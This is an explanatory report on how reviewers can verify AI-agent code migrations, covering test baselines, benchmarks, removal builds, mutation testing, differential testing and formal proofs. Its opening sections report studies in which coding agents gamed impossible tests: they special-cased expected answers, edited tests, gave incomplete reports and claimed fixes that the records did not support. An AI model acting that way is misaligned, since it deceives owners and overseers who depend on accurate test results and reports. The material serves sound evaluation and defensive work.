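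Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, complicate the comparison. The best preparation is to run the baseline several times and record how often each test fails. Suppose a test fails in 5% of many runs on the old program and in three of ten runs on the new one. If its failure rate had not changed, three or more failures in ten would happen only about 1% of the time. The reviewer should treat this as a regression until someone finds another cause.

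Rerunning a test until it passes hides intermittent failures that the migration introduced. A test that now fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If CI retries tests automatically, the log should show every attempt. An agent that labels a test as flaky should have to show that the test also failed intermittently before the migration.

### How often do agents alter or exploit tests?

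Researchers have measured tampering mostly by giving agents tests that no correct program can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for tasks from two coding benchmarks so that they conflicted with the written specification. In "one-off" tasks they changed one expected answer, and in "conflicting" tasks they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as cheating.

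On tasks based on real issues in software repositories, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off cases and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off versions of short programming puzzles, it cheated in only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, interfered with the comparison, or gave different answers to repeated calls. On the conflicting repository tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used several methods.

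Making the tests read-only stopped the agents from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Ghosh tested three on the short puzzles in 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 in 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of Sonnet's cheating came in one-off tasks, where its rate was 43%. Each time, the delivered code contained a special case that fitted the wrong answer.

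For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 simpler Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. Of the models below, each run 120 times, Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run, GPT-5.6 Sol in 103, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 83 each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 78. Sonnet's rates of 43% and zero come from different tasks and instructions, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

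The agent edited a test file in only 27 of these 467 cheating runs. In the rest, it changed its program to satisfy the bad test, so "all tests pass" was true. Restoring the owner's test files would not expose such a program. The reviewer would have to look for code that treats a test's input differently from other input, which is hard to automate with simple rules. Ghosh searched the programs for values copied from the tests and found 20 of 44 cheats in a separate set of cases. A language model that read the reports or the full records found all 55 cheats in the main study. In *ImpossibleBench*, however, language-model monitors caught only 42–65% of cheating on the larger repository tasks.

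Asking the agent can help. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what had changed and why, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheating runs. Before that question, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52 runs. But Ozer and Nti also had their agents submit reports, and those agents clearly explained the conflict in only 142 of the 467 cheating runs.

Clear instructions had a larger effect. In the puzzles with conflicting tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop if a test was flawed and explain the problem. Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet not to special-case tests, and its cheating fell from 22 of 60 tasks to 1. Ozer and Nti told agents to leave a contradictory test failing and explain why, and none cheated in 280 runs.

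These rates apply to impossible tests, but most tests in a migration are possible to pass. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents on ordinary tasks, found that agents added no skip markers in 504 steps. In all 288 steps with readable commands, the agent ran the test suite before its final message. Agents edited test files in 445 steps, but the tasks had asked for new tests.

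A migration can still contain a few impossible tests. An old test may require the exact wording of a Python error message, which the Rust version would not naturally produce. An agent told to make every test pass could add a special case just to produce that message. It is safer to tell the agent to leave such a test failing and report it, so that a person can decide what the new program should do.

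Outside coding tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each.

Cheating can also change what a set of passes appears to show about a model. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using disallowed methods as cheating, and it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup.

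METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it scored the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it accepted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

### When the records are right and the conclusion is wrong

Gao studied how agents interpret the result of a check after it has run. In one experiment, two models each reported on 16 software checks under four conditions, producing 128 outputs. The conditions varied whether the models received complete execution records and a description of the software issue. The models gave a verdict in 122 outputs, and every verdict was correct. But in 16 outputs the model misreported facts about the run, and in another 11 it got the facts right but claimed more than the evidence allowed. Of the 128 outputs, 95 met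 the requirements on both facts and scope.

A reviewer who checked only the verdicts would have found no errors. In the billing migration, the verdict "the invoice tests passed" could be correct, but it would not support adding "so refunds work" to the report.

Models can also conclude too little from a record. In one condition of an earlier experiment, a Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but reached the right verdict in only 32 of those. In the other eight, it declined to give a verdict even though the facts were sufficient for one.

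Gao also examined 118 attempts by two models to repair real software, across 31 tasks. In one attempt on Django, a Python web framework, the agent edited a function that the test runner also needed to start up, and the edit used a name that the agent had not imported. The runner crashed before it reached either of the two requested tests. The result should have been "unknown", but the agent claimed a fix. When Gao used the original function for startup only and then restored the agent's version, both tests ran and failed.

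A migration that replaces the build system or the test framework can have the same problem, because it changes how the tests are started. An error at startup may leave a log with no failed tests because no test began.

In another Django task, the tests ran and passed even though the agent had not fixed the bug. The agent had to repair an explicit "flush" command, which sends waiting text to its destination at once, but it instead made every write flush automatically. The test wrote some text, called the flush command, wrote more text, and checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The writes had caused one, so the test passed although the command still did nothing. The change also broke output destinations that accept writing but have no flush operation.

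The repair experiments used two fairly small models on tasks chosen to expose these problems, so they are not evidence of how often such errors occur in practice. Gao also notes that ordinary, broader tests caught several of the other faulty repairs. In the flush case, even the additional official tests passed. Gao found the fault by clearing the record of earlier flushes before calling the command.

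## How can a reviewer establish that the old code was replaced?

A reviewer may confirm that all 12,000 billing tests ran on the right commit and passed, yet the program may still be written in Python. Hong and colleagues call this problem Blindness. The original program passes every test derived from it, so more tests cannot show that anyone replaced it. Their SWE Refactor Bench therefore checks replacement and behaviour separately. To check the benchmark itself, they rejected a task's set-up unless the untouched original passed all of its own tests.

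### How SWE Refactor Bench judges a migration

The benchmark contains 20 open-source repositories totaling 867,062 lines of code, ranging from an upload server with 803 lines to the SQLite database with 358,006. Seven tasks change the language, seven the framework, three the platform and three the build tools. Each agent works alone in a container without internet access. It has the original code and the tools for the old and new technologies, but not the material used for scoring. Each submission then goes through three stages.

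The first stage audits whether the migration happened. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new source code and answers 5 to 10 questions written for that repository. It must cite evidence for every failure. It answers each question three times independently, and the majority answer counts. One failed question is enough to reject the submission.

Eight questions apply to cmark, a C library for converting Markdown text that agents had to rewrite in Rust. Some are about leftover code, such as whether the build still compiles any C or links in a prebuilt copy of the original. Others are about evasion, such as whether the tested version is the one users get by default. One is whether the implementation is really in Rust.

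The second stage consists of 130,118 fixed checks across the 20 tasks, with expected answers recorded from the originals. A submission must pass every check for its task.

In the third stage, six coding agents each get an hour with both versions and look for a difference in behaviour that the fixed checks missed. Five have an assigned area, such as a set of web addresses or the installed files, and the sixth may look anywhere. An agent must support any complaint with a counterexample, meaning a test that passes on the original and fails on the migrated version, and the failure must recur three times.

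A submission that fails the audit or any fixed check scores 0. Otherwise its score is

0.4 + 0.6 × s/6,

where s is the number of verifying agents that found no counterexample. If two of the six find one, s is 4 and the score is 0.8. Only a submission with s = 6 counts as accepted, so one that all six agents broke still scores 0.4. Hong and colleagues report average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

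### Where the 520 runs stopped

Hong and colleagues tested eight models in 26 configurations, most of which differ in how much reasoning effort the model may use. Each configuration attempted every task once, for a total of 520 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one fixed check | 150 | 28.8% |
| Failed the audit but passed every fixed check | 30 | 5.8% |
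| Passed the audit but failed at least one fixed check | 252 | 48.5% |
| Passed both, then lost to a counterexample | 60 | 11.5% |
| Accepted | 28 | 5.4% |

In total, 340 runs passed the audit. Of those, 88 also passed every fixed check, and 28 of the 88 then passed review by the verifying agents. Thirteen of the 20 tasks have no accepted solution. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, scored 47.0 and had 5 of its 20 submissions accepted.

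The 118 runs that passed every fixed check are the relevant ones for a reviewer who has been told that all tests pass. Thirty of them, or 25%, failed the audit. Hong and colleagues say these 30 preserved behaviour by skipping the migration, which is too harsh on at least five of them. Those five, all on cmark, had replaced the C with Rust and passed seven of the eight questions. They failed the one about substance because the Rust copied the C statement by statement, including its manual memory management. Rust's main attraction is that its compiler prevents most memory errors, and writing Rust this way requires switching that protection off. The rewrite was therefore no use to an owner who wanted safer code, though it might have satisfied one who only wanted to stop maintaining C.

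The larger group of failures, 252 runs, replaced the old technology but changed the program's behaviour. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them, and 18 runs failed exactly one. On a web application moved from Vue to React, four different models failed only one of 21,769 checks, and it was the same one each time. The original shows its home page at an address ending in "/#/", but the new version shows it at one ending in "/", which breaks existing bookmarks and shared links.

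The verifying agents found their counterexamples in a median of 17 minutes. In the migrated version of ChartMuseum, a server for software packages, one extra space in a request's header sends an upload to a different part of the program than in the original. The person who wrote the fixed checks had not known that the old framework handled such spaces in its own way.

Results also varied by the type of migration:

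| Type | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Accepted | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |

The acceptance rate is 7.7% for both build-tool and framework replacements, although the mean score is much higher for build tools because more of those runs reached the third stage and earned partial credit there. Most of the accepted submissions also came from a few tasks. All six for build tools came from one Python cryptography library, all four for platforms from one JavaScript engine, and nine of the 14 for frameworks from the 803-line upload server. Each row covers so few tasks that only the low result for language rewrites looks like a pattern, since just two of the seven language tasks produced any accepted submission.

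The agents behind the 5.4% figure had one attempt and no human help, several configurations used little reasoning effort, and a single wrong answer in thousands meant failure. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often supervised migrations succeed.

### Can the audit's judge be trusted?

The audit depends on a language model's reading of the code, so Hong and colleagues checked its consistency by comparing the model's three answers to each question. All three agreed on 96.3% of 3,536 questions. The disagreements still matter because a submission that fails even one question is rejected. Of the 340 runs that passed, 35 had at least one question on which the answers split two to one. A reviewer who asks a model such a question only once could get the opposite result by chance.

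Two software engineering researchers who were not involved in the project then judged 156 runs on six tasks without seeing the model's verdicts. Their verdicts matched the model's on 140 runs. In 14 of the other 16, the model had rejected a migration that the researcher considered genuine, and in two it had accepted one that the researcher rejected. Neither of those two passed the later stages. The researchers worked from the same questions as the model, so their agreement shows that the model applied those questions much as a person would, but not that they were the right questions.

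GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, but it did not favour GPT models. It passed 57.1% of their submissions and 72.5% of those by other models, a gap that Hong and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in quality.

The third stage depended more on the choice of model. The two verifying agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 broke 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 submissions, while the other four broke between 21.6% and 26.1%. Without the two Opus agents, 46 submissions would have survived instead of 28. Acceptance therefore means that these six agents found nothing in an hour each, and a stronger set of agents would probably accept fewer submissions.

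### Checks that need no model

The most direct check a reviewer can make with ordinary tools is a removal build. The reviewer takes a clean checkout of the delivered commit, deletes every file in the old language, builds the program on a machine without the old language's tools or a network connection, and runs the full test suite on the result. If the Rust tax module only forwards requests to Python, either the build or the first test of a taxed invoice will fail. The network has to be off because the new program could otherwise download the old component or send requests to a server that still runs it.

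Some old tools are hard to remove. Rust normally uses a C compiler to link the compiled parts of a program, so a C-to-Rust project may not build without one. The reviewer can replace the compiler with a short script that allows linking but rejects any C source file.

A removal build can succeed even though the migration is incomplete. The agent may have committed a compiled copy of the old program, which needs no compiler. The program may still call Python in code that no test runs. A feature that the agent left out needs no Python either, so leaving it out causes no error. The five cmark submissions would also have passed, since they contained no C.

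Text searches find some of what the removal build misses. The reviewer searches for imports of old libraries, calls to old functions, old build commands, compiled files, and the constructs that let one language call another. Following the chain of references is important. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how DoorDash, a delivery company, removes outdated feature flags, which are settings that switch parts of a program on or off. Its agents search for the constant that defines the flag, the function that wraps it, and every place that calls the function. A search for the constant alone would miss those callers. Text searches also miss renamed old code and names that the program assembles while running, and they return harmless matches in comments.

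Old code that nothing calls any more is a separate problem because it affects neither the tests nor a removal build. Agents leave a lot of it behind unless someone asks them to delete it. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects back into newer versions, where it made tests fail, and measured how many of those lines agents removed. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, removed 76.2% on average and got every test to pass in only 23% of 200 tasks.

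On a 40-task subset, Yuan and colleagues replaced the instruction to clean up with a general request to repair the program. The share of obsolete lines that agents removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points in all three models tested. GPT-6.1 Sol removed 69.5% of the obsolete lines with the clean-up instruction and 37.2% with the general request. It fully repaired 15% of the tasks in both cases, so its test results did not reveal the extra code it had left. These were clean-up tasks in working projects, so the percentages may not apply to migrations. Still, an owner who wants the old Python code removed should say so in the instructions and count the Python lines that remain.

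Dead-code tools list files and functions that nothing else uses. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) uses one called knip. The reviewer should run such a tool on both the old code and the new, because a new function that nothing calls may be a replacement that the agent wrote but never connected.

A reviewer who checks that the old code is gone also needs to check that nothing else depended on it. In one *RepoClean* task, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the program still needed and wrote a test to confirm it was gone. That test passed, but another that had passed before now failed.

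The reviewer also searches for stubs, which are functions with the right name and no real content. In Rust, an unfinished function often contains the marker "todo!" or "unimplemented!". Tests do not always expose stubs. *CodeMeepo* reports that one test for a small library still passed when every function was a stub. A search will find the standard markers and phrases such as "not implemented", but it will miss a tax function that always returns zero, because that looks like finished code.

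The last of these checks compares the public interfaces of the old and new programs. For a library, the interface is the exported symbols (the names of functions that other programs can call), and for a web service, it is the routes (the addresses to which it responds). Tools can list these for each program, and anything on the old list but not on the new one is either an omission or a deliberate change. However, the comparison doesn't cover internal functions, and a wrapper around the old code produces a perfect match.

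### An inventory of the old code

None of these checks reliably finds a feature that the agent forgot. To find one, the reviewer needs a list of everything the old program contained, with the replacement for each item. *CodeMeepo* describes such an inventory as a map from each component of the old code to the new components that perform its function. One old function may become several new ones, or several may merge into one. The migration is complete only if every component in scope has an entry and each replacement contains a real implementation rather than a placeholder.

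A tool should extract the list of old functions from the commit used for the baseline run. If the agent writes the list, it may leave out functions that it also overlooked during the migration. The agent can fill in the replacements, because a script can check whether they exist.

Suppose that the old billing program has 2,400 Python functions. The agent supplies a replacement for each function it migrated, and a script looks up every one in the Rust code:

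| Result | Functions |
|---|---|
| Replacement exists, with no stub marker or call to Python | 2,214 |
| Owner agreed in advance to drop the function | 96 |
| Replacement calls Python | 34 |
| Replacement contains a stub marker | 7 |
| Agent named a replacement that does not exist | 11 |
| Agent named no replacement | 38 |

The agent named replacements for 2,266 functions, so it could truthfully report that it had mapped 98% of the functions in scope. The script finds problems with 52 of these replacements. Of those, 34 call Python, all in the tax module, which the agent wrapped instead of rewriting. The other 18, seven stubs and 11 missing replacements, go back to the agent.

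The reviewer needs to read only the 38 short functions without an entry, not the whole change. The agent merged 25 of them into other functions, and Rust's standard library makes nine more unnecessary. The remaining four split refunds across several payment cards, and nothing in the new program does this. The omission may also explain why 12 refund tests disappeared from the suite.

For each of the 2,214 functions in the first row, the script has established that a function with the stated name exists, contains no obvious stub and does not call Python. The function may still do the wrong thing, or the rest of the program may never use it.

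The inventory can also be too coarse to show that the agent carried over only nine of a function's ten business rules. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) describes a much finer inventory. The researchers had Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, move 12 features of a business system for shopping malls from Visual Basic 6 to C#. Before judging the results, the engineer who maintains the old system went through nearly 36,000 lines by hand and listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations.

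The agent reproduced 231 of these 331 items, or 70%. The share was 92% for simple features and 47% for the most complex. Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions, such as a missing validation or a whole approval process, and the other six were items that the agent implemented incorrectly. The agent worked in a single pass with no later corrections and averaged under five minutes per feature, so a longer process might omit less. But if a migration fails in this way, a reviewer who reads only the new code is likely to miss most of the faults, because they are omissions.

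Many of the missing rules were in the code behind on-screen forms rather than in the classes that held the main business logic. For example, the agent left out a filter that removed invalid records when a form loaded its list of brands. An inventory of classes and functions could show the brand feature as migrated even though the filter was missing. The inventory should therefore also include forms, settings, scheduled jobs and database queries.

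Even with a complete list, reviewers can disagree about whether a rule was carried over. A second engineer independently assessed the 160 business rules and agreed with the first on 149. Most of the 11 disagreements concerned rules that the agent had only partly carried over. In one, the agent had correctly rewritten a check that no two mobile devices share an identification number, but the code that creates or updates devices never calls it. The first engineer counted the rule as missing, and the second counted it as present. A script that matches names would also have marked it as present. A dead-code tool might not have flagged the check either, because the agent had given it its own web address, and such tools often treat anything with an address as in use.

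### CodeMeepo's parity verifier

Someone usually has to read the replacement code to tell whether it is a real implementation, and *CodeMeepo* assigns this job to a language model called the parity verifier. After the other agents have finished translating, the verifier compares the old and new code component by component, except for anything the owner has excluded. It has no tool for editing files, so it cannot fix or hide what it finds. It reports each component that is missing, stubbed or only partly present, along with its location in the old code. The workflow turns these gaps into new tasks, and the verifier runs again after the other agents have worked on them. The cycle stops when the verifier finds no more gaps or the workflow reaches its limit on rounds.

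The main evidence comes from one migration from Python to Rust, of xcvrd, a 15,554-line program that manages the plug-in optical modules of network switches. After the planned work was finished, the verifier found four behaviours of the original that the new program lacked and none of the 105 tests exercised. The new program did not wait for a newly inserted module's signal to settle, delay start-up until the port settings were complete, or update its list of monitored modules when someone added or removed a port. It also lacked the original's command-line options. The agents added all four, and the final version also passed all 105 tests.

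Those four gaps are real omissions that a perfect test score would have hidden. What else the verifier missed is unknown, because nobody checked its eventual report of complete coverage against an independent inventory. The paper does not report how often the verifier raises false alarms, and it does not compare the workflow with and without the verifier. The workflow passed 105 tests on xcvrd and a rival system passed 53, but the two differ in several ways besides the verifier. *CodeMeepo* calls the verifier's report "a fallible assessment" and suggests comparing lists of symbols with ordinary tools to confirm that every old component has a counterpart.

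An owner could measure the verifier's error rate before relying on it. The owner would take a finished port, remove 50 functions, replace another 50 with plausible stubs, and count how many of the 100 the verifier reports.

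## How much does a passing test suite prove about behaviour?

Even if all 12,000 billing tests ran on the right commit and passed, and no Python remains, the suite can still miss a mistake. This happens when no test uses an input that triggers the mistake, or when the tests that do trigger it never check the part of the result that is wrong.

### Tests that run code without checking it

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, such as both sides of an "if". A test that calls a refund function without checking the result raises coverage as much as a test that checks the exact amount refunded, but it fails only if the function crashes.

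Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes how the company used agents to move 86 services, about 500,000 lines of Go, into one TypeScript program. The old code had no tests, so agents first wrote some, aiming for high coverage. Coverage rose, but the engineers found tests that supplied a fake reply from another service, ran the code and asserted nothing.

Mindstone deleted the suite and had agents write about 7,500 new tests in a stricter framework. The framework records every database write, outgoing request and message, and fails any test that does not assert every one. Agents could still mark a field as "any value", so a script ran the tests twice and compared the recorded values. In one service, 57 of 108 such fields held the same value both times, so the tests could have checked them. Mindstone reports no behavioural regressions after the switch, but this is the company's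 own account, and its stated reason is that every service passed the same tests as before.

O'Callaghan's *You can't trust agent tests* is another single account, this one about moving 53 test suites for web components from the tool Enzyme to React Testing Library. One migrated test asserted that an element with a certain accessibility role was absent, but the role was invalid, so the assertion could never fail. The component already worked, so every new test passed from the start and nothing would have exposed a bad assertion.

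O'Callaghan's remedy was to break the component on purpose and confirm that the test failed. The migrating agent did not do this reliably, even when explicitly told to. A second agent, given only that job, worked through every test and fixed every problem that human reviewers had found. Migrating 22 suites cost about $13 in a single pass and about $62 when done suite by suite with the second agent.

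Tests with real assertions can also use mostly ordinary inputs. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests that four language models wrote for complex Java functions. Where a negative number was a relevant input, the tests that ran included one in only 23.8% of cases, compared with over 93% for true-or-false values. The billing program records refunds as negative amounts, so a test suite with the same gap could easily miss a refund that is off by a cent.

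### Mutation testing, step by step

Mutation testing applies O'Callaghan's remedy to a whole program:

1. The tool runs the suite on the unchanged program and confirms that it passes.
2. It makes a copy with one small fault, known as a mutant. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) gives the example of changing > to < in one place.
3. It runs the suite on the mutant. If any test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.
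4. It repeats this with other faults.
5. Someone reads the survivors and removes equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input. For example, a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one behaves the same whether it stops when the counter equals 10 or when it is at least 10.

The mutation score is then

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Suppose the tool can make 40,000 mutants of the new billing program, and the suite takes six minutes to run. Testing them all would take one machine 167 days. The reviewer tests 400 drawn at random from the full list, which takes 40 hours on one machine or four hours on ten. The suite kills 300. The reviewer reads the 100 survivors and finds that 20 are equivalent, so the score is 300/380, or 79%. With a sample of this size, the score for the whole program is probably between 75% and 83%.

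The location of the survivors is more useful than the score. Of the 80 survivors that are real faults, 31 are in the refund code. The suite killed only 4 of the 35 non-equivalent mutants sampled there, compared with 296 of 345 elsewhere, so the reviewer knows to test refunds next. An owner can run the same check on the old program before the migration, while there is still time to add tests.

Mutants differ from many of the faults that migrations introduce. Nearly all the failures that Alves and colleagues found were omissions, and leaving out an approval process is a different kind of fault from changing one comparison. A good mutation score shows that the suite can detect small errors in code that is present.

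### Does the score predict that tests will catch real faults?

*Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* reports that the testing literature typically treats a mutation score above 80% as good. But detecting 80% of mutants doesn't mean detecting 80% of real faults, and the relationship between the two is uneven.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured bug detection on 318 Java methods, each with a known bug and its fix. They had 11 models write over 100,000 tests. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed method and failed on the buggy one.

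When the models wrote tests from the fixed code, those whose suites had higher mutation scores also detected more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, but it rests on only 13 points, one for each model setting. The correlation between branch coverage and bug detection was equally strong. Among suites by the same model, however, both correlations were weak. The mutation score may therefore help an owner choose a model to write tests, but it is much less useful for predicting which of that model's suites will catch a real regression.

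The 0.86 correlation applies when the score counts every mutant in the method. When Zhao and colleagues counted only mutants in code that the tests ran, the correlation fell to 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant. A reviewer should therefore check that the tool's score includes mutants in code that no test reaches.

The models did worse when they wrote tests from the buggy code. One method wrongly treated two copies of "abc" as different because the program stored them differently. A model read the method and wrote a test asserting that they were different. In this setting, coverage no longer indicated whether a suite would detect the bug. Mutation testing does not apply because it needs a passing suite, and a test that exposes the bug fails.

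If an agent writes tests by reading its own new Rust code, the tests may assert the migration's mistakes as correct behaviour. Those tests would pass, and they could also kill many mutants in mutation testing.

### Tests that predate the migration

Translated tests have a similar weakness, because the agent can make the same mistake in the program and the test. Suppose an old Python test checks how the program halves a 7-cent refund by comparing the result with −7 // 2, which is −4. The agent translates both the program and the test into Rust, writing −7 / 2 in each. In Rust that gives −3, so the test passes even though the refund is wrong. If the original test had contained the number −4, a faithful translation of the test would have failed, though the agent might then have changed the expected answer to −3.

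*CodeMeepo* points out that a port can pass tests written during the migration either because the port improved or because the tests became weaker. An independent suite that predates the migration, and that the agent cannot change, rules out the second explanation.

The suite must also test the program from the outside so that it can run on both the old and new versions. The 105 tests for xcvrd, the network-switch program, plug in emulated optical modules and inspect the resulting database tables and hardware reads. They never call the program's own functions, so the same tests work on the Python original and the Rust port. Mindstone's agents wrote each test once, and a build setting determined whether it ran against Go or TypeScript. A script rejected tests that called Go functions directly.

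In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) found a case where the choice of tests hid a fault. His2Trans, a research translator, ported a small text library whose "append" function should add only the first n characters of a text. The port ignored n and added the whole text. All 14 of His2Trans's own tests passed, but none of them called the function. The port fails the original project's test for that function.

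Even an independent suite can miss regressions, as happened in the Bun port and in many of the SWE Refactor Bench submissions that passed every fixed check.

### Comparing the old and new programs

Differential testing uses the old program's outputs as the expected results, so it needs only inputs, which can come from recordings, real users or a generator.

A tester can record the old program's outputs on chosen inputs and compare the new program's outputs with them. Three of the xcvrd tests do this with saved database tables. The recordings remain useful after the owner retires the old program, but they don't show what it would have done with other inputs.

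To replay production traffic, the owner records the requests real users send to the old program. A tester restores a copy of the database to its state at the start of the recording, sends the new program the same requests in the same order, and compares the responses and database writes. The new program must send payments and emails to stand-in services, or the test would charge customers twice. If an early difference changes stored data, many later responses will differ too, so the tester should start with the first difference. Real traffic includes combinations that no tester would think of, but a recording only includes what happened while it was made, so one from June will not contain year-end invoices.

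Fuzzing generates inputs automatically. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* describes a typical set-up for C and Rust.

In this 2025 study, a fuzzer generates inputs, and a small C program passes each one to both the old function and the new one until the results differ or time runs out. The researchers count a timeout as a success, but it shows only that the fuzzer found no difference in the time allowed.

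Random inputs are unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs at a single value. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives the example of a COBOL tax calculation that charges 24% on incomes up to and including 191,950. A Python version with < in place of <= charges 32% at exactly that income, so the tax is 61,424 instead of 46,068. Three tax brackets have this fault, and the income field can hold ten billion values, so a million random incomes would have about a 0.03% chance of hitting one of the three. A tester is far more likely to find such faults by collecting the constants in the old code and trying each one, along with the values just above and below it.

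An agent can also write a fuzzer for the program being tested. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025), letting an agent build fuzzers improved overall performance by 2% and cut model costs by about 12%, compared with having it look for mismatches manually.

### Differences that are not faults

Some differences between the old and new programs' outputs are harmless, but a tester who ignores differences too broadly will also hide real faults. A useful first step is to run the old program twice on the same inputs. Anything that differs between those two runs would differ even if the migration were perfect.

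- **Intended changes.** The owner approves each one as a narrow rule, such as new wording for one error message, and every other difference remains a failure. Mindstone avoided the problem by porting the old bugs too and leaving improvements until later.
- **Time.** Both programs read the same artificial clock. If that is impossible, the tester excludes only the timestamp and still compares the rest of the record.
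- **Randomness.** The same starting seed may produce different numbers in two languages. The tester can record the random values that the old program used and feed them to the new one.
- **Concurrency.** If two orders may finish in either sequence, the tester compares the final balances and the set of invoices. Where sequence matters, as with a payment and its refund, the comparison must keep it. Repeated runs with varied timing help, because a single run shows only one sequence.
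- **Rounding in scientific code.** *Kaizen* (2026), which compares programs for graphics processors with their translations, allows a configurable error. An invoice total should match exactly.

C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array. If an input triggers one of these operations, the old program has no defined answer, so the new program cannot be wrong on that input. Hassnain therefore counted a difference between the two programs only if the C program passed automated checks for such operations and gave the same result under several compiler settings.

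### What differential testing finds in translated code

Of 34 C-to-Rust translators surveyed, eleven had runnable releases of both the original C and the translated Rust. Hassnain re-tested all eleven and found defects in translations from every one. Of the 160 separate defects, 93 caused wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs.

Hassnain also planted small faults to see how many the new tests would catch. The results for seven of the translators show why a low defect count can mislead:

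| Translator | Translations tested | With a defect | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | At least 78% in whole-number functions, 60% in others |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 88%, whole-number functions only |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | At least 75% |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 20% |

The tests for C2SaferRust missed four fifths of the planted faults, many of them in code that the test inputs never reached, so its translations may well contain more defects than the re-test found.

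The translators' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. For 81 of these, the check had never compared the original and the translation on an input that exposes the defect. One translated compressor had passed a million random inputs, each at least ten characters long, but it writes nothing when the input is empty, while the original writes a valid empty file. About half of ACTOR's defects involved reading numbers. C's usual functions accept " 12" with a leading space, but Rust's standard function rejects it.

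In three of the other five cases, the check ran an input that could expose the fault but compared only part of the result. One compared only the exit status of a test program that returns zero even when its tests fail. Checks that compared the whole result did better. FLOURINE's fuzzer had rejected all six of its defective files, but the release included them instead of the accepted versions.

These are research tools, and most of the translations are single functions or small programs, so the defect rates are not estimates for a current coding agent on a large migration. A reviewer can still look for the same gaps in any check.

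### What a formal proof can add

Formal equivalence checking is meant to cover every input at once. A tool turns the old and new programs into formulas, f and g, and a solver searches for an allowed input x where f(x) ≠ g(x). If the solver finds one, it returns it as a counterexample, as it did with the income of 191,950. If it proves that none exists, the two formulas agree on every allowed input.

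Tools can already prove that some individual translated functions are equivalent to the originals. *RustAssure* (2025) reports that its tool established equivalence for 33 of the 38 translated functions that compiled. Such a proof may still leave out part of a function's behaviour. Hassnain found that RustAssure's check replaces certain calls to other functions with stubs, so it could not detect that a translated file reader passed on the wrong value for an empty field.

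Whole business programs are much harder. Blain's tool, Ironproof, translates COBOL to Python by fixed rules and then tries to prove the two equivalent. Of 2,345 COBOL programs, 782 had at least one output that the tool could express as a formula. It proved 606 of those 782 equivalent, including 92.3% of the ones written by Blain's project and 52.6% of the ones written by others. Most of the 606 take no input, so the proof covers a single calculation. Only 14 proofs cover a range of inputs that affect a proved result. Of 75 programs from two public collections of business software, the tool could model none from start to finish.

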